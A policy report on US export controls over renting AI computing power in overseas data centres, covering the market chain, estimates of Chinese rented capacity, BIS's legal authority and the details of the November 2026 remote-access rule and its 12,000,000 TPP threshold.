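# Governing remote access to AI computing power across borders: authentication and attribution

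## How AI computing power is rented across borders

Remote access to AI computing power means using the chips in someone else's data centre over a network, without taking delivery of them. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised processors working together, and many companies rent at least part of that capacity. The customer sends its code and data over the network and receives the results the same way. The data centre's location makes little difference to the customer, even if it is on another continent.

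Cross-border rental matters to governments because it can provide computing power from chips that are under export controls. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese company that rents the same chips in Malaysia gets their computing power, while only data crosses the Chinese border. Business Standard, citing Nikkei Asia, reported in November 2026 that data centres in Southeast Asia have rented out more and more capacity to Chinese customers since the controls began. In this example, the United States is the controlling state, which tries to restrict the use of the computing power, and Malaysia is the host state, where the data centre is located.

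Tan (2026) argues in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that it makes little sense to block the sale of a chip while letting the same buyer rent its computing power. Renting cannot fully replace owning chips, since an autonomous weapon, on Tan's account, still needs a chip within physical reach. But rented machines are enough for training a leading model, for intelligence analysis and for most commercial work. Renting was also less restricted than buying. King (2026) notes in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that US rules barred Chinese customers from buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and licences for the older H200 reportedly stopped at 75,000 chips per customer, while renters faced no cap on either.

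Such rentals were legal until the autumn of 2026. BIS then issued an interim final rule, the remote-access rule, which has been in force since 19 November 2026. It requires a US licence for certain data centres abroad that supply large amounts of computing power to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed states, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Some operators that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

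### From the chip supplier to the finished model

A rental looks like a deal between two parties. Usually there are more.

The chain starts with the chip supplier, most often Nvidia, which can set its own conditions. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Tom's Hardware), citing the Financial Times, reports that Nvidia verbally told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese firms. Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied this.

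The next party in the chain is the owner of the chips, who often buys them with borrowed money. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports, for example, that bankers were weighing whether to finance Nvidia chips that Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company, would buy to supply computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. That arrangement would involve four parties, not counting whoever provides the building that houses the chips.

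The building belongs to a landlord, who provides floor space, electricity and cooling and may have no login on any machine inside. Landlords sell capacity in megawatts. Bridge Data Centres, a landlord in Malaysia, was at one point due to rent 68.4 megawatts to the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, according to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. The number of megawatts roughly indicates how many chips a hall can hold, but not who uses them.

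The operator runs the machines. It installs the software, opens accounts and replaces broken hardware. It may also own the machines. Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* describes non-Chinese operators that own and run the facilities and lease capacity to Chinese laboratories. The operator can also be Chinese. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that Chinese cloud companies and facility operators are expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

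A reseller may stand between the operator and the user, buying capacity wholesale and selling it under its own name, so that the operator has one customer on its books when there are really dozens. The next party is the contracting customer, the company that signs the contract and pays. The customer's account may be used by an engineer who works for the customer, a sister company or a contractor, but often a program connects with no person present. The last party is the company that receives the trained model, which is a file of numbers. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on an ordinary hard disk. Whoever obtains that file has the benefit of the whole training run, even if they have never accessed the data centre.

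A large American cloud company may fill the middle roles itself. In the Southeast Asian market, the roles are more often split, and each party then tends to know little about anyone in the chain beyond those it deals with directly.

### Kinds of rental, and who controls the machine

"Renting computing power" covers several different products. For anyone trying to identify who is using the chips, the important difference is who has administrator rights, which let the holder install software on a machine, read its files, create accounts and delete logs.

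| Kind of rental | What the customer gets | Who holds the administrator's rights |
|---|---|---|
| Colocation | Space, power and cooling for machines that the customer brings | The customer. The landlord has the door key and the power switch |
| Bare-metal rental | Whole physical machines that belong to someone else | The customer, on the operating system. The operator normally keeps the network and the small management computer that can restart or wipe each machine |
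| Virtual machines | A simulated computer that runs on all or part of a physical one | The customer inside the virtual machine, the operator on the layer of software beneath it |
| Managed training service | A place to submit code and data for a training run | The operator. The customer controls its own job and nothing else |
| Access to a finished model | An interface that takes in questions and returns answers | The model's provider, or the operator that hosts it. The customer has none |

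In colocation, unlike the other arrangements, the customer owns the chips, so ordinary chip controls apply when it buys them. For example, ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200 chips for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS, according to ChinaTalk, returned the applications without action. Colocation matters to remote access mainly when an operator places its machines in another company's data centre and then rents them out.

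With each row down the table, the customer has less control and the operator can see more of the work. With bare metal, the operator can measure electricity use, network traffic and hardware health, but must guess the rest. With a virtual machine, the operator could in principle read the customer's memory unless the processor encrypts it. With a managed service, the operator's software schedules each job, so it records which account submitted the job, how many chips it used and for how long. A provider of finished models can keep every question and answer.

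Tan observes that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor their users' workloads, partly for privacy, though they have the technical capability. This is a fair description of the lower half of the table, but it overstates the capability of operators in the upper half, who would first have to put their own software on machines that the customer administers. Customers with very large training runs tend to want whole machines, for performance, so operators often have the least visibility into the runs that most worry a controlling state.

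### How much computing power China rents

The most widely circulated estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. In October 2026, it estimated that remote access to data centres abroad would supply about 24% of China's total computing capacity at the end of 2026 and 31% at the end of 2027. Roughly three quarters of the overseas capacity would be in Southeast Asia. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* reports these figures, citing Deutsche Welle. The 2027 figure was forecast before the remote-access rule, so it is best read as a projection of what would happen if rentals remained unrestricted.

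ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian account of a South China Morning Post report, gives IFP's estimates of China's AI computing power in H100-equivalents. A chip's H100-equivalent is its peak number of operations per second at 8-bit precision, divided by the same figure for Nvidia's H100. The measure is widely used, although it ignores memory and software, which matter a great deal in practice. IFP put China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027, counting Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. Remote access accounted for about 1 million of the 2026 total and 2.8 million of the 2027 total, so rented capacity would have made up over 40% of the computing power China added in 2027.

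The press reported single figures without margins of error, so the best available test of their reliability is to compare them with other people's estimates.

In May 2026, King estimated upper and lower bounds for how much computing power China rents. For the upper bound, she started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the main US chip suppliers sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. Removing sales to China and to buyers that offer no cloud services left 16 million, and removing the capacity that US frontier laboratories occupy left 11 million. After sorting through a residual group of buyers, she arrived at about 9 million that anyone could rent. This figure measures what was on the market and isn't evidence that China rented it. For the lower bound, she added up the rentals that journalists had reported and got 670,000, about a thirteenth of the upper bound. King thinks the true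 amount is probably near the lower bound, if the press reports are accurate.

ChinaTalk estimated the rented share at more than a third in April 2026 and about a fifth in November. The shares differ mostly because the estimated total rose, while the estimated amount rented changed little. In April, ChinaTalk estimated that China rented about 1 million H100-equivalents out of a total of 2.8 million. IFP's October estimate was also about 1 million, but out of 4.6 million. ChinaTalk's November estimate was roughly 1.2 million, and its figures imply a total of something like 6 million, though it warned that its numbers were "illustrative, not gospel".

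That total is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reached 2.8 million H100-equivalents by adding up chips from every source, and claimed confidence only to within an order of magnitude. ChinaTalk's second article under that title reached the same number by estimating how much work China's AI services do. It estimated that this work requires about 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that only 20% of the national stock is in use at any moment. The article allows a range of 10% to 30%, which would give totals of 5.6 million to 1.9 million, so the match between the two articles is weak evidence for the 2.8 million figure. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025.

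The agreement on about a million rented is only somewhat more encouraging. King and ChinaTalk both rely on press reports and on data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centres and chip sales, so they could easily share the same errors. Such sources are best at picking up big sites. ChinaTalk finds that three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch tracks at sites with links to Chinese tenants. A few hundred machines rented through a reseller in Europe would not show up, and neither would rentals inside the United States, about which Tan notes there is much less information.

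Nobody collects a direct count of how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. If cloud providers track how much they rent to these companies, they do not publish it, and as far as King knows they do not give it to the US government either. The number of Chinese tenants is not a useful substitute. Tens of thousands of Chinese companies use data centres in Malaysia, by one estimate in The Star's *How Malaysia's data centres became the engine powering China's AI ambitions* (2025), but many use them to store data from shopping sites and video apps, which does not require advanced AI chips. More fundamentally, a provider cannot add up the computing power that Chinese companies use without knowing which of its customers are Chinese companies or are using the machines on behalf of one.

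### Four questions about one session

That knowledge consists of the answers to four questions: which company holds the account, who is logged in, what is being computed, and for whom. It is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to all four.

Suppose that Merbau Compute, an invented company in Singapore, rents five hundred machines from an operator in Johor. The engineer who logs in works for a staffing agency in Hanoi and uses credentials that Merbau gave her. Her program trains a speech model that a start-up in Dubai designed, and the start-up's name appears throughout the code. The start-up is making the model for a company in Shenzhen, which has paid for everything and receives the model when the run ends.

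Merbau holds the account, the agency's engineer is logged in, and the machines are computing the Dubai start-up's model for the company in Shenzhen. All four answers are true and nobody has forged a document, but only the Shenzhen company is restricted.

Different tools help find each answer. A know-your-customer check establishes who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. Here it would identify Merbau. Authentication checks that whoever opens a session holds the credentials issued to an account, and it would correctly accept the engineer. Logs might show a long training run on five hundred machines, and perhaps the start-up's name. Attribution means connecting the use to the company responsible for it or benefiting from it. In this case it depends on a contract between companies in Dubai and Shenzhen and on where one file went after the run. The operator in Johor has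 neither the contract nor a record of where the file went. A US official who wanted all four answers documented would have to ask companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Vietnam, the United Arab Emirates and China.

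## The legal grounds for reaching a data centre abroad

A US official can order a company in Malaysia or Singapore to name its customers only if the United States has a legal connection to the company or to something the company has. Four such connections matter for rented computing power: the location of the machines, the nationality of the company providing the service, the nationality of its staff, and the origin of the chips.

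Territory gives a state the most power over a data centre. Malaysia can order an operator in Johor, whoever owns it, to keep records, let inspectors in or switch machines off, and it can send the police if the operator refuses. The United States has the same power over a data centre in Virginia, but it can't send its police to enforce an order in Johor.

A state can regulate its own companies' activities abroad on the basis of their nationality. The United States can regulate what an American cloud company does with its machines in other countries because the company's headquarters are within reach of American courts. The Commerce Department relied on this connection in January 2024, when it proposed requiring US cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. But customers can avoid such a rule by switching to a foreign provider. For example, a rule for US providers does not bind a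 Singaporean company that rents out its own machines and has no American headquarters.

A state can also regulate its own citizens wherever they work. US export rules limit what "US persons", who include citizens and permanent residents, may do for certain foreign projects, even if no American product is involved. BIS revised these limits in October 2023 along with its controls on chipmaking equipment. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, BIS tried not to make it too hard for Americans to work for companies headquartered in the United States and closely allied countries. An operator in Johor could avoid such a limit by hiring an engineer who is not a US person.

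That leaves the chips, and most of the American claim over foreign data centres rests on them.

### How US law follows a chip

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting civilian items with military uses, cover goods, software and technology, and can still apply to an item after it has left the United States. Sending a server from California to Singapore is an export, and sending it on from Singapore to Malaysia is a reexport. If one company in Malaysia then hands it to another, that is a transfer (in-country), which the EAR define as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence for any of these steps, and the person who needs it may be a foreigner who has never dealt with an American company.

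Nvidia's advanced chips mostly come from factories in Taiwan, so many of them have never been in the United States. The EAR can still apply to them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain foreign-made goods if they are the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if they come from a plant that depends on equipment made with it. BIS has kept a worldwide version of this rule for advanced chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, and a covered chip stays covered after someone builds it into a foreign-made server. Foreign-made products are often exempt from the EAR if controlled US parts make up only a small share of their value, but under the remote-access rule, a party that knows of a prohibited use cannot rely on that exemption.

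The United States therefore has a legal claim on nearly every Nvidia server in a South-East Asian data centre, and on whoever holds it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the remote-access rule applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the hardware. The claim is hard to enforce because BIS cannot enter the data centre and disconnect the servers, but it can make the operator's next purchase harder. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Suppliers generally need a licence to send controlled items to a company on that list. The threat of being listed is serious for an operator that plans to expand with American chips, but much weaker if the operator already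 has all the chips it wants.

### Why renting was not an export

For seventeen years, BIS's view was that none of these rules covered renting computing capacity. In a January 2009 advisory opinion on grid and cloud computing, it concluded that supplying computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An advisory opinion is a written answer to a question about how the regulations apply. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists another opinion from 2011.

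The EAR apply when someone ships or transmits an item. Renting out computing capacity falls outside them because the provider lets the customer use a machine but, in BIS's words as quoted by WilmerHale, "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

BIS treated software on American servers in much the same way. Legal 500 explains that a foreigner's use of such a program over the network was not an export, so long as the user could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. The test was whether the user received an item, regardless of how much they benefited from the use. This test is reasonable for an office in Shanghai that uses an accounting program in Ohio, but it applies equally to a Chinese laboratory that trains a leading AI model on ten thousand rented H100s.

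The opinions concern dealings between the provider and its customer. They do not exempt the earlier shipment of chips to the data centre, which was an ordinary export or reexport. Several later attempts to restrict renting therefore do so by regulating that shipment.

### Attempts to close the gap

The broadest attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It would have required a licence to send advanced chips to almost anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies and a cap on the amount many other countries could receive. It would also have let approved companies build data centres abroad under a single authorisation, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). BIS designed these authorisations around the usual division of a data centre between a landlord, an owner of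 the machines and a user. A company authorised to build worldwide would have had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, report to BIS, and accept limits on what it did with the chips.

BIS would have controlled the chips and required companies that wanted them to accept conditions on their use, so this approach did not depend on calling a rental an export. But the rule never had practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and that month BIS, now under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce the rule. The formal repeal came with the remote-access rule in November 2026.

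BIS replaced the Diffusion Rule with guidance, part of which covers renting computing power. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, a supplier may provide chips or services to a cloud company that trains AI models for a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The supplier should treat this as a red flag, a warning sign it has to investigate. BIS was concerned that the models might be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained models capable of supporting such uses also risked being added to the Entity List.

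The guidance could mention services because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind the EAR, gives the government some power over what US persons do in support of weapons programmes and foreign military intelligence, whether or not they ship anything. This narrow power is of little use against a Chinese company that rents chips to train an ordinary commercial chatbot, and such rentals continued.

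In January 2026, BIS again imposed conditions, this time on licences for chips going to China. Under a rule in the Federal Register, a company that receives chips under these licences must screen its customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Like the Diffusion Rule's conditions, this requirement binds only companies whose chips need a licence.

Meanwhile Congress worked on the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS the missing power by adding remote access to what it can license under ECRA. Senators McCormick and Wyden introduced the Senate version, S. 3519, in December 2025, and the House passed its own version, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Under the Senate version, the Commerce Department could require a licence after determining that the access puts US national security at risk, according to Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick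 and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The bill would not restrict any rental by itself.

The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026, and it will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, may become law first. It began as a measure on chip sales, and the White House has added provisions on Chinese access to US chips in overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that the updated text would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

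Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December congressional leaders and the last committee chairman whose consent was needed had agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill. The bill had not yet passed, though Eastland notes that Congress has passed one every year for half a century. If it passes, Congress will settle part of the dispute over BIS's authority, but only for the kinds of access that the final text covers.

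### Whether BIS has the authority

For now the remote-access rule rests on ECRA as it stands. WilmerHale doubts that ECRA supports all of it. The firm's objection can be set out as an argument with three premises:

1. ECRA gives BIS power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items (leaving aside the narrow power over US persons).
2. Renting out computing power is none of these, because the customer receives no item.
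3. The remote-access rule requires a licence for renting out computing power.

If all three are true, the rule goes further than the statute allows.

There is little dispute about what ECRA covers. Critics who say it does not cover renting computing power can cite BIS's own advisory opinions, which took the same position. WilmerHale adds that BIS pressed for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought the law had to change before it could regulate remote access. When McCormick introduced the Senate bill, he said BIS "has no authority to require a license" for remote access to advanced chips.

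I would not — no court should be expected to — treat McCormick's remark as decisive.

A senator promoting a bill has an incentive to call the existing law inadequate, and an agency may ask Congress to confirm a power it thinks it probably has. The advisory opinions are better evidence, because BIS stood by them for so long. They may also carry more weight now, because since 2024 federal courts have had to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, where they used to defer to any reasonable reading by the agency.

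BIS's reply targets the third premise. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reports that BIS presents the rule as a logical extension of its existing chip controls. On this view, BIS is still licensing the supply of chips, and the rental is the end use that makes a licence necessary. Export law has worked this way for decades. An exporter who knows that an ordinary pump is going to a foreign missile programme may need a licence, which would cover the supply of the pump and not the building of missiles.

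How good the reply is depends on when the chips arrived and when the Chinese customer did.

If a supplier ships new servers to Johor knowing that the operator will rent them to a Chinese company, BIS has strong legal grounds to regulate the shipment, because it is an export or a reexport and BIS may consider its purpose. The old opinions don't prevent this, because they were about what the customer receives.

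Suppose that the servers have been in Johor since 2024, serving a Japanese customer, and the operator replaces that customer with a Chinese one. The servers stay in place and keep the same owner. BIS states in the rule that a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" is a transfer (in-country), and the EAR's definition of a transfer includes a change of end use. But the operator can argue that the end use hasn't changed, because it bought the servers to rent them out and is still doing so. To call this a change, BIS has to define a chip's use by who benefits from it, which is close to licensing the service itself. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reads the rule roughly this way, as requiring licences "based on services provided through the use of items".

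BIS's position is weakest where an operator served the same Chinese company on the same machines before and after 19 November 2026. Nothing has changed in that case, so it is hard to see what the operator has transferred. The rule nevertheless requires such operators to obtain a licence within 90 days if they want to continue. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify the prohibition this licence would lift.

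BIS now offers the partial answer that a 2023 control on chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China already covered some rentals. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) is openly sceptical, because the 2023 text did not expressly mention computing power delivered as a service and the market had gone on renting for years. BIS may not need to win this point to make operators comply. Greenberg Traurig describes the penalty for operators that miss the deadline as future export restrictions, and there is no serious doubt that BIS can refuse the next shipment of chips.

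As of early December 2026, no one appears to have challenged the rule in court. A challenger would be suing BIS, the agency that decides whether it can buy more chips. It would probably have to argue that BIS acted entirely outside its statute or violated the Constitution, because ECRA exempts BIS's export-control work from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing over a federal rule.

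Even a successful challenge might change less than it seems. The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. BIS could write conditions about remote users into those licences, as it did in January 2026 for chips going to China. Any remaining dispute would then mainly concern chips already in place.

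### Data centres inside the United States

BIS's argument applies only to chips that have left the United States. As National Law Review explains, the new control covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers, which must take place within a foreign country. A Chinese company that rents machines in the United States is therefore outside the rule, however many it rents. This is odd, because the United States could most easily command the operator of machines on its own soil. No law requires this operator to seek a licence before it serves the customer.

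The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June 2026, would go no further than letting cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). Providers that chose not to look for misuse would have nothing to report.

The Remote Access Security Act would go further. According to IAPS's summary, the Senate text defines remote access as a "foreign person of concern" using a "cloud infrastructure service" to access an item on the Commerce Control List, the EAR's list of controlled items. The definition does not depend on where the machine is, so BIS could apply it to a data centre in Virginia as well as one in Johor.

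The difficulty is in the words "cloud infrastructure service". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology sorts cloud services into three types. Bare-metal and virtual machines are infrastructure as a service, managed training is platform as a service, and access to a finished program such as a chatbot is software as a service.

The Senate bill covers only infrastructure as a service. A Chinese laboratory that needed a licence to rent five hundred machines could do the same training run without one on the same provider's managed platform, perhaps on the same machines. IAPS recommends adding platform as a service and explicitly naming managed machine-learning services. This seems right, since the operator of a managed service sees more of each job and so is better placed to comply.

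The House bill is broader and appears to cover software as a service too. That would close the gap for managed training, but it could also give BIS power over who may use American AI models. IAPS describes a letter that has already raised the question of that power. In it, the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic, the American AI company, that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on controls against military intelligence and referred to sending or taking a model out of the country. It was unclear whether using a model over the network counted as either, but Anthropic shut off access as if it did. IAPS thinks Congress could use the bill to settle what BIS may control here, provided it sets careful limits.

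The Senate bill's definition of the customer may matter just as much. A foreign person of concern is the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, an entity located or headquartered in one of those countries, or a person subject to its jurisdiction, with Hong Kong and Macau included. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company does not clearly fit that description, though the remote-access rule would treat it as restricted because of its parent. If BIS read the bill's wording narrowly, a Chinese company could rent machines in Virginia through its Singapore subsidiary without needing a licence.

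## The US rule of November 2026, step by step

The remote-access rule adds § 744.24 to the EAR. Under this section, a person needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer an advanced AI chip if they know it is going to a data centre that supplies, or will supply, restricted companies with more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP of computing power. Total processing performance (TPP) is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, and aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips.

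The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule on 15 November 2026. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, when it appeared in the Federal Register. It uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, to mean artificial intelligence, so an "SI model" is any AI model, regardless of its capability. This wording comes from an executive order, according to a footnote in the rule itself, the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

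### Covered chips, data centres and customers

BIS identifies controlled goods by codes on the Commerce Control List. Section 744.24 covers most of codes 3A090 (advanced chips) and 4A090 (computers and servers built around them), along with the associated software and technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the section also covers related entries for products that contain such chips but are listed under other headings, such as 5A002.z for encryption equipment. High-bandwidth memory, which has its own paragraph in 3A090, is exempt.

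The data centre can be in any country except the United States. One in Frankfurt is covered in the same way as one in Johor, and WilmerHale notes that there is no exception for data centres abroad run by American companies.

China is the main target, with Hong Kong counted as part of it, but many other countries are restricted too. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 destinations in Country Group D:5, including Cambodia, Iraq, Lebanon and Nicaragua, while National Law Review counts 22. A Cambodian bank is therefore a restricted company. A French company whose engineers log in from Shanghai is restricted only if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a restricted country.

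### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

A chip's TPP combines its speed with the precision of its arithmetic:

TPP = 2 × R × b

Here R is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula includes the 2 because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations.

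An H100 can perform 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832. On 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast, but the numbers are half as long, so its TPP is the same.

Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives about 757.96. An operator can therefore supply 757 H100s, which add up to 11,984,824 TPP, and stay under the threshold. With 758 the sum is 12,000,656. National Law Review worked out the equivalents for other hardware:

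| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack, with 72 B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 rack, with 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

For the GB200 racks, four add up to 10,368,000 TPP and five to 12,960,000.

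This is a low threshold. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. If Chinese companies rent roughly a million H100-equivalents abroad, as the estimates earlier in this report suggest, 758 chips are less than 0.1 per cent of that total.

TPP is also a crude measure because it is based on the manufacturer's peak figures and ignores memory and networking. 758 H100s in one fast cluster therefore count the same as 758 in loosely connected machines, although the cluster is far better for training a large model.

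### A limit on capacity, with no limit on computation

The threshold applies to the number of chips a restricted company can use, regardless of how long it uses them. A tenant with 757 H100s could therefore do a great deal of work without anyone needing a licence under § 744.24.

To see how much, suppose that the tenant trains a model for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each H100 has a peak speed of 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so assume that they average 40% of that peak, which is a reasonable figure for a well-run job. The total is then:

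757 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. The 90-day run could therefore train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 5.5 trillion tokens. If the tenant kept going for a year, it would reach about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations, still without a licence.

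A tenant with 1,514 H100s could finish the 90-day job in 45 days, but its operator would be at twice the permitted capacity. Whether a computation needs a licence can therefore depend on how fast it runs.

A speed limit hinders large projects much more than small ones. A run of 10²⁶ operations, about 43 times the size of the 90-day run, would take 757 H100s more than ten years at the same utilisation, and the model would be obsolete by the time it was finished. To train it sooner, the restricted company would have to rent many small clusters in different places and find a way to make them work together, or obtain the capacity by other means.

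Limiting capacity is also more practical than limiting total computation, because an operator usually knows how many chips it has assigned to a customer, even if it has no access to the software on them. To limit total computation, the operator would also have to know how hard the chips worked and when, and someone would have to add up the customer's computation across all operators.

### When several sites count as one

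The rule adds together capacity across "linked data centers", because renting from several data centres would otherwise be the obvious way round a limit on each one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes linked data centers as facilities on a physical or digital network that lets them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data.

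Suppose an operator rents 400 H100s in Johor and another 400 in Jakarta to a company in Shenzhen. Each site supplies 6.3 million TPP. If the operator runs the two sites as one pool, the threshold applies to their combined 12.7 million TPP. If the sites share only an owner, the threshold applies to each separately, and both are under it.

Most large cloud companies connect their sites to some extent, so the amount of connection matters. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer and Morrison Foerster describe linked sites as sharing resources, balancing workloads *and* replicating data, while Katten writes *or*. A site in Jakarta that only stores backup copies of data from Johor would be linked under Katten's description but perhaps not under the other firms'. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity for restricted customers from the rest, and that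 the industry raise the matter in its comments to BIS, which are due by 19 January 2027.

The definition is harder to apply when the customer links the facilities. A restricted company could rent 400 H100s from each of two unrelated operators and install its own software to split a training run between them. This would be slow over ordinary long-distance connections, but it may still be possible. The operators would not share resources with each other, and they might not know that they had the same customer. The definition concerns what facilities can do together, and it is doubtful that two companies' data centres become linked because one tenant's software uses both.

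### What the supplier knows

A supplier needs a licence under § 744.24 only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use at the time of the transaction. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier may still need a licence even if it is not certain of the use.

The supplier must also obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them, and be able to show this information to BIS.

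A note to the section treats it as a red flag if the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information. The supplier is then presumed to know of the restricted use unless it resolves the matter before going ahead. Suppose an operator in Bangkok refuses to tell Nvidia's distributor anything about its tenants because its contracts are confidential. The distributor can look for reliable information elsewhere, apply for a licence or call off the sale. It cannot ship the servers and later argue that it did not know who would use them. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a lack of customer information is not evidence that no licence is required.

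This gives suppliers a strong reason to ask questions and operators a strong reason to answer them. But the presumption arises when information is missing, so it does little about information that is complete but misleading. In the earlier example, Merbau Compute, an invented Singapore company, rented machines for a training run whose real beneficiary was in Shenzhen. The operator could hand over a complete file on Merbau with nothing false in it, and the presumption would not arise.

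The note is written for a supplier who deals with a data centre, so it fits less well when a data centre operator rents out machines it already has. That operator would be asking its own customer whom it is working for. If the customer refuses to say, the operator may still be aware of a high probability that the customer is working for a restricted company. It is less clear whether the automatic presumption also applies to the operator.

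### Three hard cases

If two unrelated restricted customers, one in Shenzhen and one in Beijing, each rent 400 H100s in the same building, each has 6.3 million TPP and together they have 12.7 million. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule is unclear on whether the operator has to add the two amounts together.

The text is unclear about whether to add up the computing power provided to all restricted tenants or count them separately. The section refers to access for "companies" and measures what the data centre provides, which suggests adding them up. But the preamble, where BIS explains the rule, refers to a significant volume of computing power for "an entity", which suggests counting them separately. Katten advise operators to keep a running total for each customer group, which would count unrelated tenants separately.

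Adding the companies' chips together seems the better reading. Otherwise a single data centre could supply a hundred restricted companies with 700 H100s each, or 70,000 chips, without a licence, and BIS can hardly have meant to allow that. But BIS is mainly worried about the training of advanced models, and sharing a building does not bring two unrelated companies with 400 chips each any closer to training one. A careful operator will add the chips together until BIS says otherwise.

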